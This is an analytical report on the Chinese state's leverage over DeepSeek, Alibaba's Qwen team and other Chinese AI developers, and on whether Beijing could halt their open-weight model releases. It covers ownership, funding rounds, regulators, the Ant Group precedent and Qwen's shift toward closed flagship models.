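# Beijing's leverage over DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Chinese AI startups

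## The companies, their open models and the question of a halt

Several Chinese companies publish AI models that anyone can download, run and change. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, whose models are among the strongest of this kind in the world. The Chinese state regulates the services of all five, has put public money into some of them and can make it hard for any of them to do business. Could Beijing, meaning the central leadership of the Communist Party and the government, make them stop releasing such models?

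A halt order is an instruction from the Chinese state, written or unwritten, to stop publishing some or all new models for download. Alibaba was still posting new models in early December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), so no blanket order was in force then. An unpublished instruction to one company about one model would be far harder for outsiders to detect.

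### Weights, API access and why a release is final

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Training adjusts these numbers until the responses are good, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

A developer can offer a model to others in two ways. With API (application programming interface) access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, and the developer can filter requests, charge for them or cut a customer off. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights, usually on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese companies by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025),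 defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. People can then run the models without going through the developer.

Open source, in the strict sense, requires more than open weights. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Hardly any major developer goes that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. This matters in a halt because outsiders who hold only the weights can adapt the last published model for years but cannot easily build its successor.

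No one can recall a model's weights after publication. The developer can delete the download page but cannot disable the copies on other people's machines. In most cases it has no legal remedy either. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for many of its models, is irrevocable by its own terms and allows anyone to repost the file. The copies are also numerous and hard to trace, and each modified version is a further copy under someone else's control. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and that about 63% of the new modified models on the site in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model.

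DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to the Yicai journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company concedes that it has less control over how people use a model once the weights are released, and that the safety filters on its servers are not included when someone downloads the model.

A halt order could therefore work only on models whose weights are still private. Developers often start selling access to a finished model shortly before they publish its weights. When Moonshot launched its current flagship on 23 October 2026, it offered API access at once and promised the weights by 4 November. An order during those twelve days could have stopped the release of the weights without interrupting paying customers' access.

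### The five developers

DeepSeek is a company of about 400 people in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023. It became famous in January 2025, when its R1 reasoning model triggered a record loss in the market value of the American chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models under the permissive MIT licence. The largest recent one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its full version came out in August 2026. A smaller, newer model, V4.1-Flash, was the most used on the model marketplace OpenRouter in the week after its October update.

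The December policy changes how DeepSeek decides on such releases. The company now assesses each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that is weaker in these areas than the best open-weight model already available can be released after ordinary safety tests. One that matches or beats that model needs further analysis, safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If it also reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its tests show a sufficient margin of safety. 刘 reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. But the company now has a named group with the authority to refuse a release, so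 an official who wanted to prevent one would know whom to contact. The policy would also give DeepSeek a respectable public reason for holding a model back.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family. It is much larger than the startups and publishes models in many sizes, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware. It has been less consistent about opening its largest models. In August 2026 it released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model behind Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a Max-class model, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). On the download page, Qwen attached a special licence instead of Apache 2.0. Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships,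 though the 凤凰网科技 report suggests that the open flagship was the exception. Alibaba promised smaller versions of the new series, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), and the 35-billion-parameter model of early December is one of them.

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max with closed weights a month after Beijing began to require registration for exports of advanced AI technology. The evidence is too limited to say much about whether this was the first sign of a halt. Alibaba sells access to the model through its own cloud, at $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.50 per million of output, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its best model off other companies' servers. The closed weights alone don't show whether that was the reason.

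Moonshot AI, by contrast, kept its promise to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world. The Beijing startup, which was founded in 2023 and makes the Kimi models, posted them on Hugging Face on 4 November, even though the registration rule had taken effect nineteen days earlier. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

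Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Lambert lists GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.2 (June) and GLM-5.3 (August) among the key open-weight releases of 2026. His list also includes M1, from June 2025, by the Shanghai company MiniMax. MiniMax launched a new flagship, M4, at the start of December 2026, though a launch does not necessarily mean that the weights are available.

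The press often groups Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax with three other startups, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI, as China's "AI tigers". Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance have also published model weights. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, so an order to the five companies above would leave many others free to continue.

### How strong the models are

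In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. For a given open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, and it grows every day until the next strong open release. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, at 368 points.

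Other measures give roughly similar results. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months between open and closed models, and found on 1 September 2026 that closed models held the first four places in the Artificial Analysis ranking and open models the next four. Kimi K3.1 Pro did even better at its launch, when only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

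The gap is wider in some fields. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The companies' own charts are a poor guide to small differences between models. Moonshot's Kimi announcement gave K3.1 Pro 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Alibaba's charts for Qwen4-Max, as Stan relays them, gave Kimi K3.1 67.2 and Opus 5.5 59.6.

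Raschka also calculated a lag of 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. If Chinese releases had stopped that week, people who need a model they can run on their own machines could have used Ergo instead, losing about three months of progress. All three of his figures compare only public models, and the American companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

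### The state bodies

The Chinese state deals with these companies through a number of bodies, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| State Council, the central government's cabinet | Issue regulations that bind companies throughout the country, and make ministries act together |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Run technology export controls, and grant or refuse export licences |
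| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Vet chatbots and similar services before they open to the Chinese public, and suspend those that break its rules |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency | Approve or hold up large projects, steer state investment, and review foreign investments on security grounds |
| Provincial and city governments | Grant or withhold land, subsidies, cheap computing power and investment from local public funds |

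The Communist Party has authority over all of these agencies. For instance, the Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Party commission, so a company it contacts may be hearing from the Party leadership as well as a regulator. Most of the powers in the table concern services, projects or money. Only MOFCOM's covers the transfer of technology abroad, the legal category closest to posting a model file on an American website.

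### Four tests for a tie to the state

A tie to the state, such as a state fund among a company's shareholders, is not enough to show that Beijing could make the company obey a halt order, though reports on Chinese AI companies often treat such ties as proof of control. State leverage means any way the state can make a company worse off for refusing, whether or not the state owns shares. Four questions help establish how much leverage a particular tie provides.

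1. Is there a channel of influence? Shares, subsidies, permits, meetings with leaders and control over employees' passports all qualify. This is the easiest test to pass, and for a large company in China the answer is nearly always yes.
2. Does the channel reach the decision to release? Someone at the state's end must be able to block the publication of weights, or to threaten the company with a loss serious enough to change its mind about that decision in particular.
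3. Would Beijing use it? A government may hold a power for years and see no advantage in exercising it. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that official support has played a substantial part in the growth of Chinese open-weight models, and add that nothing guarantees its continuation.
4. Would the order be obeyed? A company could comply, stall, comply only for its largest models or try to publish through a foreign affiliate. Individual employees might leak what their employer had agreed to withhold.

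A small passive shareholding gives the state a channel to a company but little leverage over its decisions. Suppose that a city's guidance fund, which uses public money to draw private capital into favoured industries, buys 2% of a model startup alongside a dozen private investors, with no board seat or veto. The fund receives the accounts, votes at shareholders' meetings and can phone the founder. But managers decide whether to release a model's weights without asking shareholders, and even if they did ask, 2% of the votes would not settle the matter. The fund could threaten to sell, but that would put little pressure on a startup with other investors waiting to buy. The result would be different if the 2% carried a veto over major decisions, as some small state holdings in Chinese internet companies do. It might also be different if the city supplied the startup with discounted computing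 power, but that leverage would come from the computing power and would not depend on owning shares.

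## Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek's only direct state shareholder owns 0.39% of the company. Other state-linked investors invested in 2026 through partnerships managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, bringing the state's share of DeepSeek's value to about 5%. Liang owns about two-thirds of the company and controls nearly all the votes, so Beijing could not stop a release by voting shares. Beijing has other ways to press a private company, and DeepSeek's expansion in 2026 has given it more.

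### A laboratory paid for by trading

Liang studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. During the 2008 financial crisis, he and some classmates began collecting market data to see whether software could trade on it. He settled on finance after several failed attempts to apply AI in other fields. He started an investment company with a fellow graduate in 2013 and High-Flyer in 2015.

High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund. Its programs look for patterns in prices and trade on them. Liang said in a 2019 speech that servers make the decisions in such a fund and that it has no portfolio managers. Hedge funds earn fees and a share of the profits they make for clients. By 2019 High-Flyer was managing more than 10 billion yuan.

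The fund needed computing power to train its trading models and soon bought far more than most investors would. It built its first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, in 2019 and retired it after about eighteen months. Its replacement, Fire-Flyer 2, had 5,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 625 servers by 2022. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in May 2023 that High-Flyer had obtained 10,000 A100s in all before the United States restricted their sale to China.

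In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory to research artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The only reason it gave for a separate organisation was that the research would be unrelated to its financial business. The laboratory became a separate company, DeepSeek, on 17 July. Venture capital firms were reluctant to invest because they saw little chance of selling their stakes at a profit soon, so High-Flyer funded the company itself.

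Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that tried to buy a stake in DeepSeek after its success in January 2025, according to GZERO Media. The Information reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had avoided outside money partly because investors might push it to commercialise its products too quickly. It continued to turn down outside investment for more than a year after that.

### The shareholders

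DeepSeek had five shareholders after a change on 17 November 2026, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). The company register does not list High-Flyer as a shareholder, though many accounts still call it the owner. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and Liang controls both companies.

| Shareholder | Stake | Whose money it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang's |
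| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang's |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | Investors in the second funding round |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | Investors in the first funding round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state's |

Liang's direct and indirect holdings total about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). He holds 25.60% in his own name, and the remaining 41.8% implies that he owns roughly 84% of Cheng'en.

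Liang's share of the votes is much larger because of how the two Hangzhou partnerships work. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the partnership's shares, while the limited partners supply money and collect returns. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, traced both partnerships to the same general partner, a consulting company called Hangzhou Chengce. Liang owns 99% of it. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, noted that Chengce has put up only 0.0001% of Chengyan's capital. As general partner, Chengce still controls Chengyan's 17.27% of DeepSeek votes.

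Liang's own stake and the two partnerships give him 49.9% of the votes. He almost certainly directs Cheng'en too, since most of its capital is his, and that brings his total to 99.6%. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a limited company's articles or raise its capital, and he has well over that. He is DeepSeek's "actual controller", the term in Chinese company law for whoever in fact directs a company.

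Liang has not sold any of this equity to outsiders. Before the first funding round, Cheng'en held 66% and Liang held 34%, according to *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026). Their holdings are still 9.9 million and 5.1 million yuan of registered capital, respectively, but their percentages have fallen because DeepSeek issued new equity to investors.

### The money raised in 2026

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang supplied about 20 billion himself. 郑 lists Tencent, with about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL, with about 5 billion, as the largest outside investors, followed by NetEase, JD.com, the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital, and the national AI fund, with 980 million. In April there had been talk of a $10 billion valuation. The round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion, according to The Decoder's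 *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

The second round was twice as large. It started in July with a target of 50 billion yuan and ended in October at a reported 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion). Tencent and CATL, the focus of English-language headlines, each contributed about 10 billion yuan, together less than a fifth of the total. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists all 31 investing entities from the register, with each one's share of the Chengyan partnership.

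| Group | Investors and their shares of Chengyan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest two | Tencent 9.57%; CATL, through three funds, 9.57% | 19.1% |
| State-linked | China Mobile 7.65%; CITIC Securities 7.65%; a China Life-linked fund 4.78%; China Telecom 2.87%; two entities linked to the investment bank CICC 1.91%; a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.60% | 26.5% |
| Internet companies | Meituan 2.87%; NetEase 2.39%; Trip.com 1.43%; Xiaohongshu 0.96% | 7.7% |
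| Manufacturers | Vivo 2.87%; Midea 2.87%; Luxshare 2.77%; GigaDevice 1.43%; Geely 0.96% | 10.9% |
| Investment firms | Monolith 7.17%; CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Boyu and Shixiang 3.35% each; IDG 3.32%; Shixi about 3.3%; Gaorong and Legend 2.87% each; Hengdian and Hongzhuo 1.43% each | 35.8% |

The national AI fund also invested about another 1 billion yuan, again buying its stake in DeepSeek directly. Including that money, the state-linked investors supplied about 27% of the round. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), The Information had reported the same figure on 30 October, before the list was public, and compared it with 2% in the first round.

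The 2% is a little low because it covers only the national fund, and some local governments had invested indirectly. 叶 examined the partners of the Monolith fund that took part in the first round and found public money from Zhejiang province, Beijing and Suzhou, and a fund started by a Shanghai newspaper group. These and a Beijing science-park investor make up about a fifth of the Monolith fund, which held less than 1% of DeepSeek.

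The state's 26.5% share of the Chengyan partnership amounts to about 4.6% of DeepSeek. The national fund's 0.39% and the local state money in the Monolith fund bring the state's total to roughly 5%, nearly all of which carries no voting rights.

The voting terms are known only from press reports. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), citing The Information, describes a structure meant to preserve the founder's control. The Decoder, drawing on the same report, adds that first-round investors have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The national fund is the only exception to the voting restriction, because it holds its stake directly. 郑 reports that second-round investors have no votes either. The register is consistent with these accounts, since it shows the outsiders' money in partnerships run by Liang's company, but it does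 not include the contracts. A contract could give the national fund a veto or a board seat, though no published account of the deal mentions one.

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的进展公告（更正后）* (2026), a stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun (开润股份), states that the Monolith fund, in which Korrun invested, put all of its 2.9 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first round through Chengli. This bought 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). The filing omits DeepSeek's revenue and profits as trade secrets.

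The second-round valuation of 615.5 billion yuan is reported but not confirmed. It is consistent with the register, which shows that the new equity was 17.4% of the company. At that valuation, the stake would cost about 107 billion yuan, close to the reported 105.5 billion.

DeepSeek could impose such terms because so many investors wanted to invest. 杨 reports that it gave them little information about itself and generally told those who asked for better terms that there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join the partnership structure, which state investors would presumably have changed if they had been able to dictate terms.

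### The report that officials screen investors

A March 2025 report suggested that the government was already choosing who could invest in DeepSeek. Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu wrote in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. They cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. The article's better-known claim, that some staff could no longer travel abroad freely, came from three other people.

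Firstpost broadened the claim when repeating it, reporting that the Chinese government has a say in who may invest. That is a wider power, held by a higher authority, than in the original claim. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* stayed closer to the original and suggested that the screening was meant to prevent leaks and unwanted acquisitions. A provincial office that checks visitors for those reasons might never express a view on a domestic investor such as Tencent.

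The funding rounds neither confirm nor refute the report. In its favour, the 31 names include no obviously foreign investor, and the one shareholder with special treatment is a state fund. But American rules in force since January 2025 restrict US investment in Chinese AI developers, so foreign money might have been scarce anyway. The only screening that reporters described in 2026 was DeepSeek's own. 杨 describes an investor that several fund managers wanted as a partner but DeepSeek turned down after seeing the list of names. Officials could have vetted the same lists privately, and the register would not record a refusal at that stage.

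Even if the report is right, it has limited bearing on a halt order, because being able to keep an investor out of a meeting does not give an official any authority over model weights. The screening would have been a more serious threat when DeepSeek needed investors, but the company has just raised more than 150 billion yuan.

### Whether private ownership protects the company

A private founder controls DeepSeek, but that may not protect it from the state. Two law professors, Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, make the best-known argument for this in *Beyond Ownership* (2015). They argue that knowing whether a large Chinese firm is state-owned or private does little to explain how it behaves. Both kinds depend on the state for market access and subsidies, stay close to political power, and carry out government policy.

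Milhaupt and Zheng report that 95 of China's 100 largest private companies had a founder or controller who had served in a political body such as a people's congress or a consultative conference. Officials also guide private firms without any formal right to do so, for instance by calling in managers for talks or working through industry associations. The state often has less control over the companies it owns than its shareholding suggests, because their managers have their own interests and political connections. They conclude that a company's dependence on the state is a better guide to its behaviour than its list of shareholders.

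Political connections, however, are weaker evidence of obedience than they look. A founder with a seat in a people's congress can use it to lobby, and Milhaupt and Zheng themselves stress that successful firms win favours from the state. The best reply to them is that ownership changes what the state has to do to get its way. In a large state-owned company the Communist Party picks the top managers and can replace one who resists, whereas in a private company officials must persuade or threaten an owner who loses his own money if he gives in. Nicholas Lardy, an economist who studies China, shows in *Markets over Mao* (2014) that private industrial firms earn much higher returns on their assets than state firms. That gap would be hard to explain if ownership did not affect how managers act.

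Both arguments partly fit DeepSeek. Only Liang can dismiss its chief executive, and no state shareholder could win a vote to ban open weights. This protects the company against a quiet takeover of its decisions but does little against an order from outside. In one respect it makes such an order easier to impose, because Liang cannot tell an official that his board or other shareholders would never agree when he outvotes all of them. Officials have to convince one man, whose fortune is almost entirely in China and whom the country's top leaders have already met.

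In its first two years, DeepSeek was a poor example of Milhaupt and Zheng's thesis. It had its own chips, a rich founder and no outside investors, and it sold little. It needs the state much more now. According to 证券时报, it is building its own data centre in Inner Mongolia and designing its own chips. The data centre would reportedly use 160,000 Huawei processors, and a site of that size needs land, electricity and permits, all of which officials can delay. China Mobile and China Telecom may matter more as partners than as investors because, as 刘 points out, they can connect DeepSeek to cloud services and business customers. They would not need shareholder votes to slow such a partnership down. The export registration that began in October adds a legal requirement to these dependencies.

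The stock-market listing may be the most useful of these levers until the shares start trading. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, a state-linked investor in the second round, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, 郑 reports. 刘 relays a timetable in which the company files its prospectus by the end of 2026 and lists in 2027. The Shanghai exchange has to approve the application and the national securities regulator has to register it, and either can delay without giving a political reason. Investors who cannot sell their stakes privately for years have a strong interest in a listing on schedule. While the application is pending, an official who wanted a model's weights withheld could threaten a delay that Liang's votes would do nothing to prevent.

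## Alibaba and the Qwen team: a listed company the state has disciplined before

Beijing has stopped a STAR Market listing before. In November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was to start. Regulators spent most of the next three years fining and reshaping both companies. Alibaba and Ant complied each time, although no state body controlled their shares or boards. Given that history, Alibaba would find a halt order very hard to refuse. But it began keeping its largest Qwen models closed in 2025, well before the export registration rule, and the available evidence suggests it did so for commercial reasons.

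### Ownership, directors and licences

Alibaba Group Holding is a Cayman Islands company whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The Japanese investor SoftBank owned about a third of it when it listed in New York in 2014 and has since sold nearly all of that stake. Investment funds around the world hold most of the shares, and no single shareholder controls the company.

The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers and founders, controls the board through its right under the company's articles to nominate a majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing the nomination right would take 95% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. 正见TrueView's *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, calls the partnership Alibaba's highest collective decision-making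 body and says its membership had shrunk to 17.

Alibaba's licences are more exposed to the state than its shares are. Chinese law limits or forbids foreign ownership of businesses such as telecommunications services and online publishing, and Alibaba, a Cayman company, counts as foreign. It therefore places the licences in Chinese companies that belong, on paper, to partnerships of its own Chinese managers. Alibaba controls these companies, known as variable interest entities, through contracts. The nominal owners pledge their shares to an Alibaba subsidiary, sign over their votes and grant it an option to buy them out, and the licensed companies pay the subsidiary service fees.

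Alibaba's annual reports warn that the authorities could find these contracts unlawful, in which case it might lose the licensed businesses. Most of its revenue comes from subsidiaries it owns outright, but its shopping sites and cloud services cannot operate in mainland China without licences. Voiding the contracts is hardly credible as a threat against a single model release, because many other Chinese internet companies use the same structure and a ruling against Alibaba's would frighten investors in all of them. Officials could more plausibly delay one licence renewal.

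### The 1% holdings

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding, often 1%, that carries a board seat or veto rights. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration had taken 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba media subsidiary. Company records also showed a new director with the same name as an official at the regulator. According to the newspaper, the aim was to tighten control over content at UCWeb, Alibaba's browser business, and Youku, its video streaming service.

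The reported holdings do not cover Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen team or the Cayman parent. A director of a media subsidiary can object to a film or a news feed but has no vote on a model that another part of the group develops. The Cyberspace Administration can still call Alibaba's managers about Qwen, as it could before it held any shares.

### The campaign of 2020 to 2023

Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, also controlled Ant. On 24 October 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ant was preparing to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale ever.

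On 2 November four financial regulators, including the central bank, summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of each loan they issued jointly with a bank. Ant kept only about 2% of its loans on its own books, so the regulators were seriously worried about who would bear the losses. Yet they had cleared the listing less than two weeks earlier.

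The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing on 3 November. Its notice cited the securities regulator's registration measures for the STAR Market and the exchange's own review rules, which allow a suspension when a major event may leave an applicant unable to meet the listing conditions. Ant halted the Hong Kong half of the sale the same day. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

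China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, opened an investigation into Alibaba on 24 December 2020. Alibaba had been pressing merchants to sell only on its sites. On 10 April 2021 the authority ruled that this was an abuse of market dominance under the Anti-Monopoly Law and fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The fine was 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019, and the law allows up to 10% of a year's sales. Alibaba accepted the decision the same day and did not appeal. It also had to file compliance reports for three years, a process the authority declared complete in August 2024.

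Restructuring Ant took far longer. In December 2020 the financial regulators told it to return to its payments business and correct its lending. In April 2021, under rules in force since the previous November, they required it to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, cutting his share of the votes from about 53% to 6%. That July, 32 months after the listing was suspended, the regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan for breaking rules on corporate governance, consumer protection, payments and money laundering, and said the company had fixed most of the problems.

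No authority published an order against Ma himself. He disappeared from public view after his speech, reappeared in a short video in January 2021 and later spent long periods abroad. In March 2023 he came back to mainland China and visited Yungu School in Hangzhou. Reuters reported at the time that Li Qiang, the incoming premier, had been encouraging him to return since late 2022. Ma's position now looks much more secure. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026) recounts that three years after that visit he was at the same school with Alibaba's chairman and chief executive and the heads of Ant, discussing AI with its teachers.

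How quickly Ant complied depended on what the state asked for. It could suspend a share sale in hours, but rebuilding its lending business took years. A halt order would be closer to the suspended sale, because a company can obey it by not uploading a file.

### Why Beijing eased off

In her book *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains the campaign as part of a recurring cycle. China's top leaders depend on government agencies to tell them what companies are doing. While the leadership appears to favour an industry, an agency gains little by confronting it, so problems build up. Once the leaders signal displeasure, the agencies compete to show they are acting, and together they go further than anyone planned. The leaders learn how much damage this has done only when it reaches the markets and the wider economy, and they then order the agencies to ease off.

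Alibaba lost about three-quarters of its market value between October 2020 and March 2022, and Chinese technology companies together lost more than a trillion dollars. The companies cut jobs while the property market was falling and pandemic lockdowns were slowing growth. On 16 March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He urged regulators to finish their work on internet platforms quickly and avoid measures that would hurt the markets. Alibaba's New York shares rose by more than a third that day. But Alibaba did not get its fine back, and Ma still gave up control of Ant ten months later.

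Zhang's account fits Ant well, since the same regulators approved its listing and then helped to stop it within two weeks. It also suggests that officials would probably let Alibaba keep releasing open weights until the top leadership sent a clear signal to stop, and might then discourage far more releases than the leadership intended.

The market pressure that ended the earlier campaign would be weaker, though. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, it could still sell access to the same models, and some investors might prefer that. The move would mainly harm outside developers, Chinese companies that build on Qwen and China's reputation abroad. That harm would not lower Alibaba's share price within days, so Beijing would have less reason to reverse course quickly.

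### Who decides what Qwen releases

Until March 2026 the Qwen team belonged to Tongyi Lab, a research unit under Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, was the public face of its open models. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that the core team had slightly more than 100 people, compared with nearly 2,000 in ByteDance's equivalent division. The Qwen team had published more than 400 models since 2023.

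Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has since taken direct control of the work. On 16 March he put Tongyi Lab, Qwen and three other units into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), and told staff that he would "lead ATH directly", as quoted in The Standard's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI focused business group*. In April he became head of a new group-wide technology committee, DIGITIMES reports. In June Alibaba merged its model developers with another laboratory into a unit called Token Foundry, which also reports directly to Wu.

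Liu Dayiheng, a senior researcher, became head of the Qwen language models in September, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Alibaba has not published a release-approval procedure comparable to DeepSeek's December policy. But Wu is directly in charge of the developers, so an official who wanted to stop a flagship model would need to persuade only him. Officials have more ways to put pressure on Wu than on Liang at DeepSeek, because a board can replace Wu and he must also protect a shopping business, a cloud business and the company's share price.

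### The turn to closed flagships

Alibaba's largest models have usually been closed, while most of its smaller ones have been open. The main releases since the Qwen3 generation follow this pattern, with one large exception in August 2026.

| Series | Weights published | Offered only through Alibaba's services |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025 to January 2026) | Most of the family | Max, Max-Thinking |
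| Qwen3.5 (February to April 2026) | 397-billion-parameter model and smaller ones | Omni |
| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 (from April 2026) | 3.6-27B, 3.6-35B-A3B | 3.6-Plus, 3.6-Max-Preview, 3.7-Max |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | Max, 27B, Flash | |
| Qwen4 (November and December 2026) | 35B-A3B | Max |

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model, in September 2025 with closed weights. A reasoning version followed on 26 January 2026, which businesses could use through the API, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026). Three weeks later Alibaba published a Qwen3.5 model as an 807-gigabyte file, and Willison thought the model was exceptionally good.

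Alibaba's release policy became more restrictive in the spring. Jordamøn (2026) counted three closed models in three days around the start of April: an image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. New versions of Alibaba's image and video models, which outside developers were used to downloading, also stopped appearing on Hugging Face. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as part of a continuing move from open to closed models, and notes that Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool.

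The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba launched on 3 August with a promise to release the weights the following week. Zhang Yiyi's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported the plan favourably. A 27-billion-parameter version came out under the Apache 2.0 licence on 14 August, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Forkast interprets the Max model's stricter licence as a way to protect its sales to big companies while the small version wins over developers.

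With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba therefore returned to its usual practice. TechNode reports that the small Qwen4 model from early December again carries the Apache licence.

### The reported dispute and the departures

Some accounts attribute the closed flagship models to a disagreement inside the company. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite a January 2026 Chinese press report that engineers wanted to publish the weights in full while managers cared more about API revenue. They add that the disagreement may have contributed to Zhou Jingren's departure.

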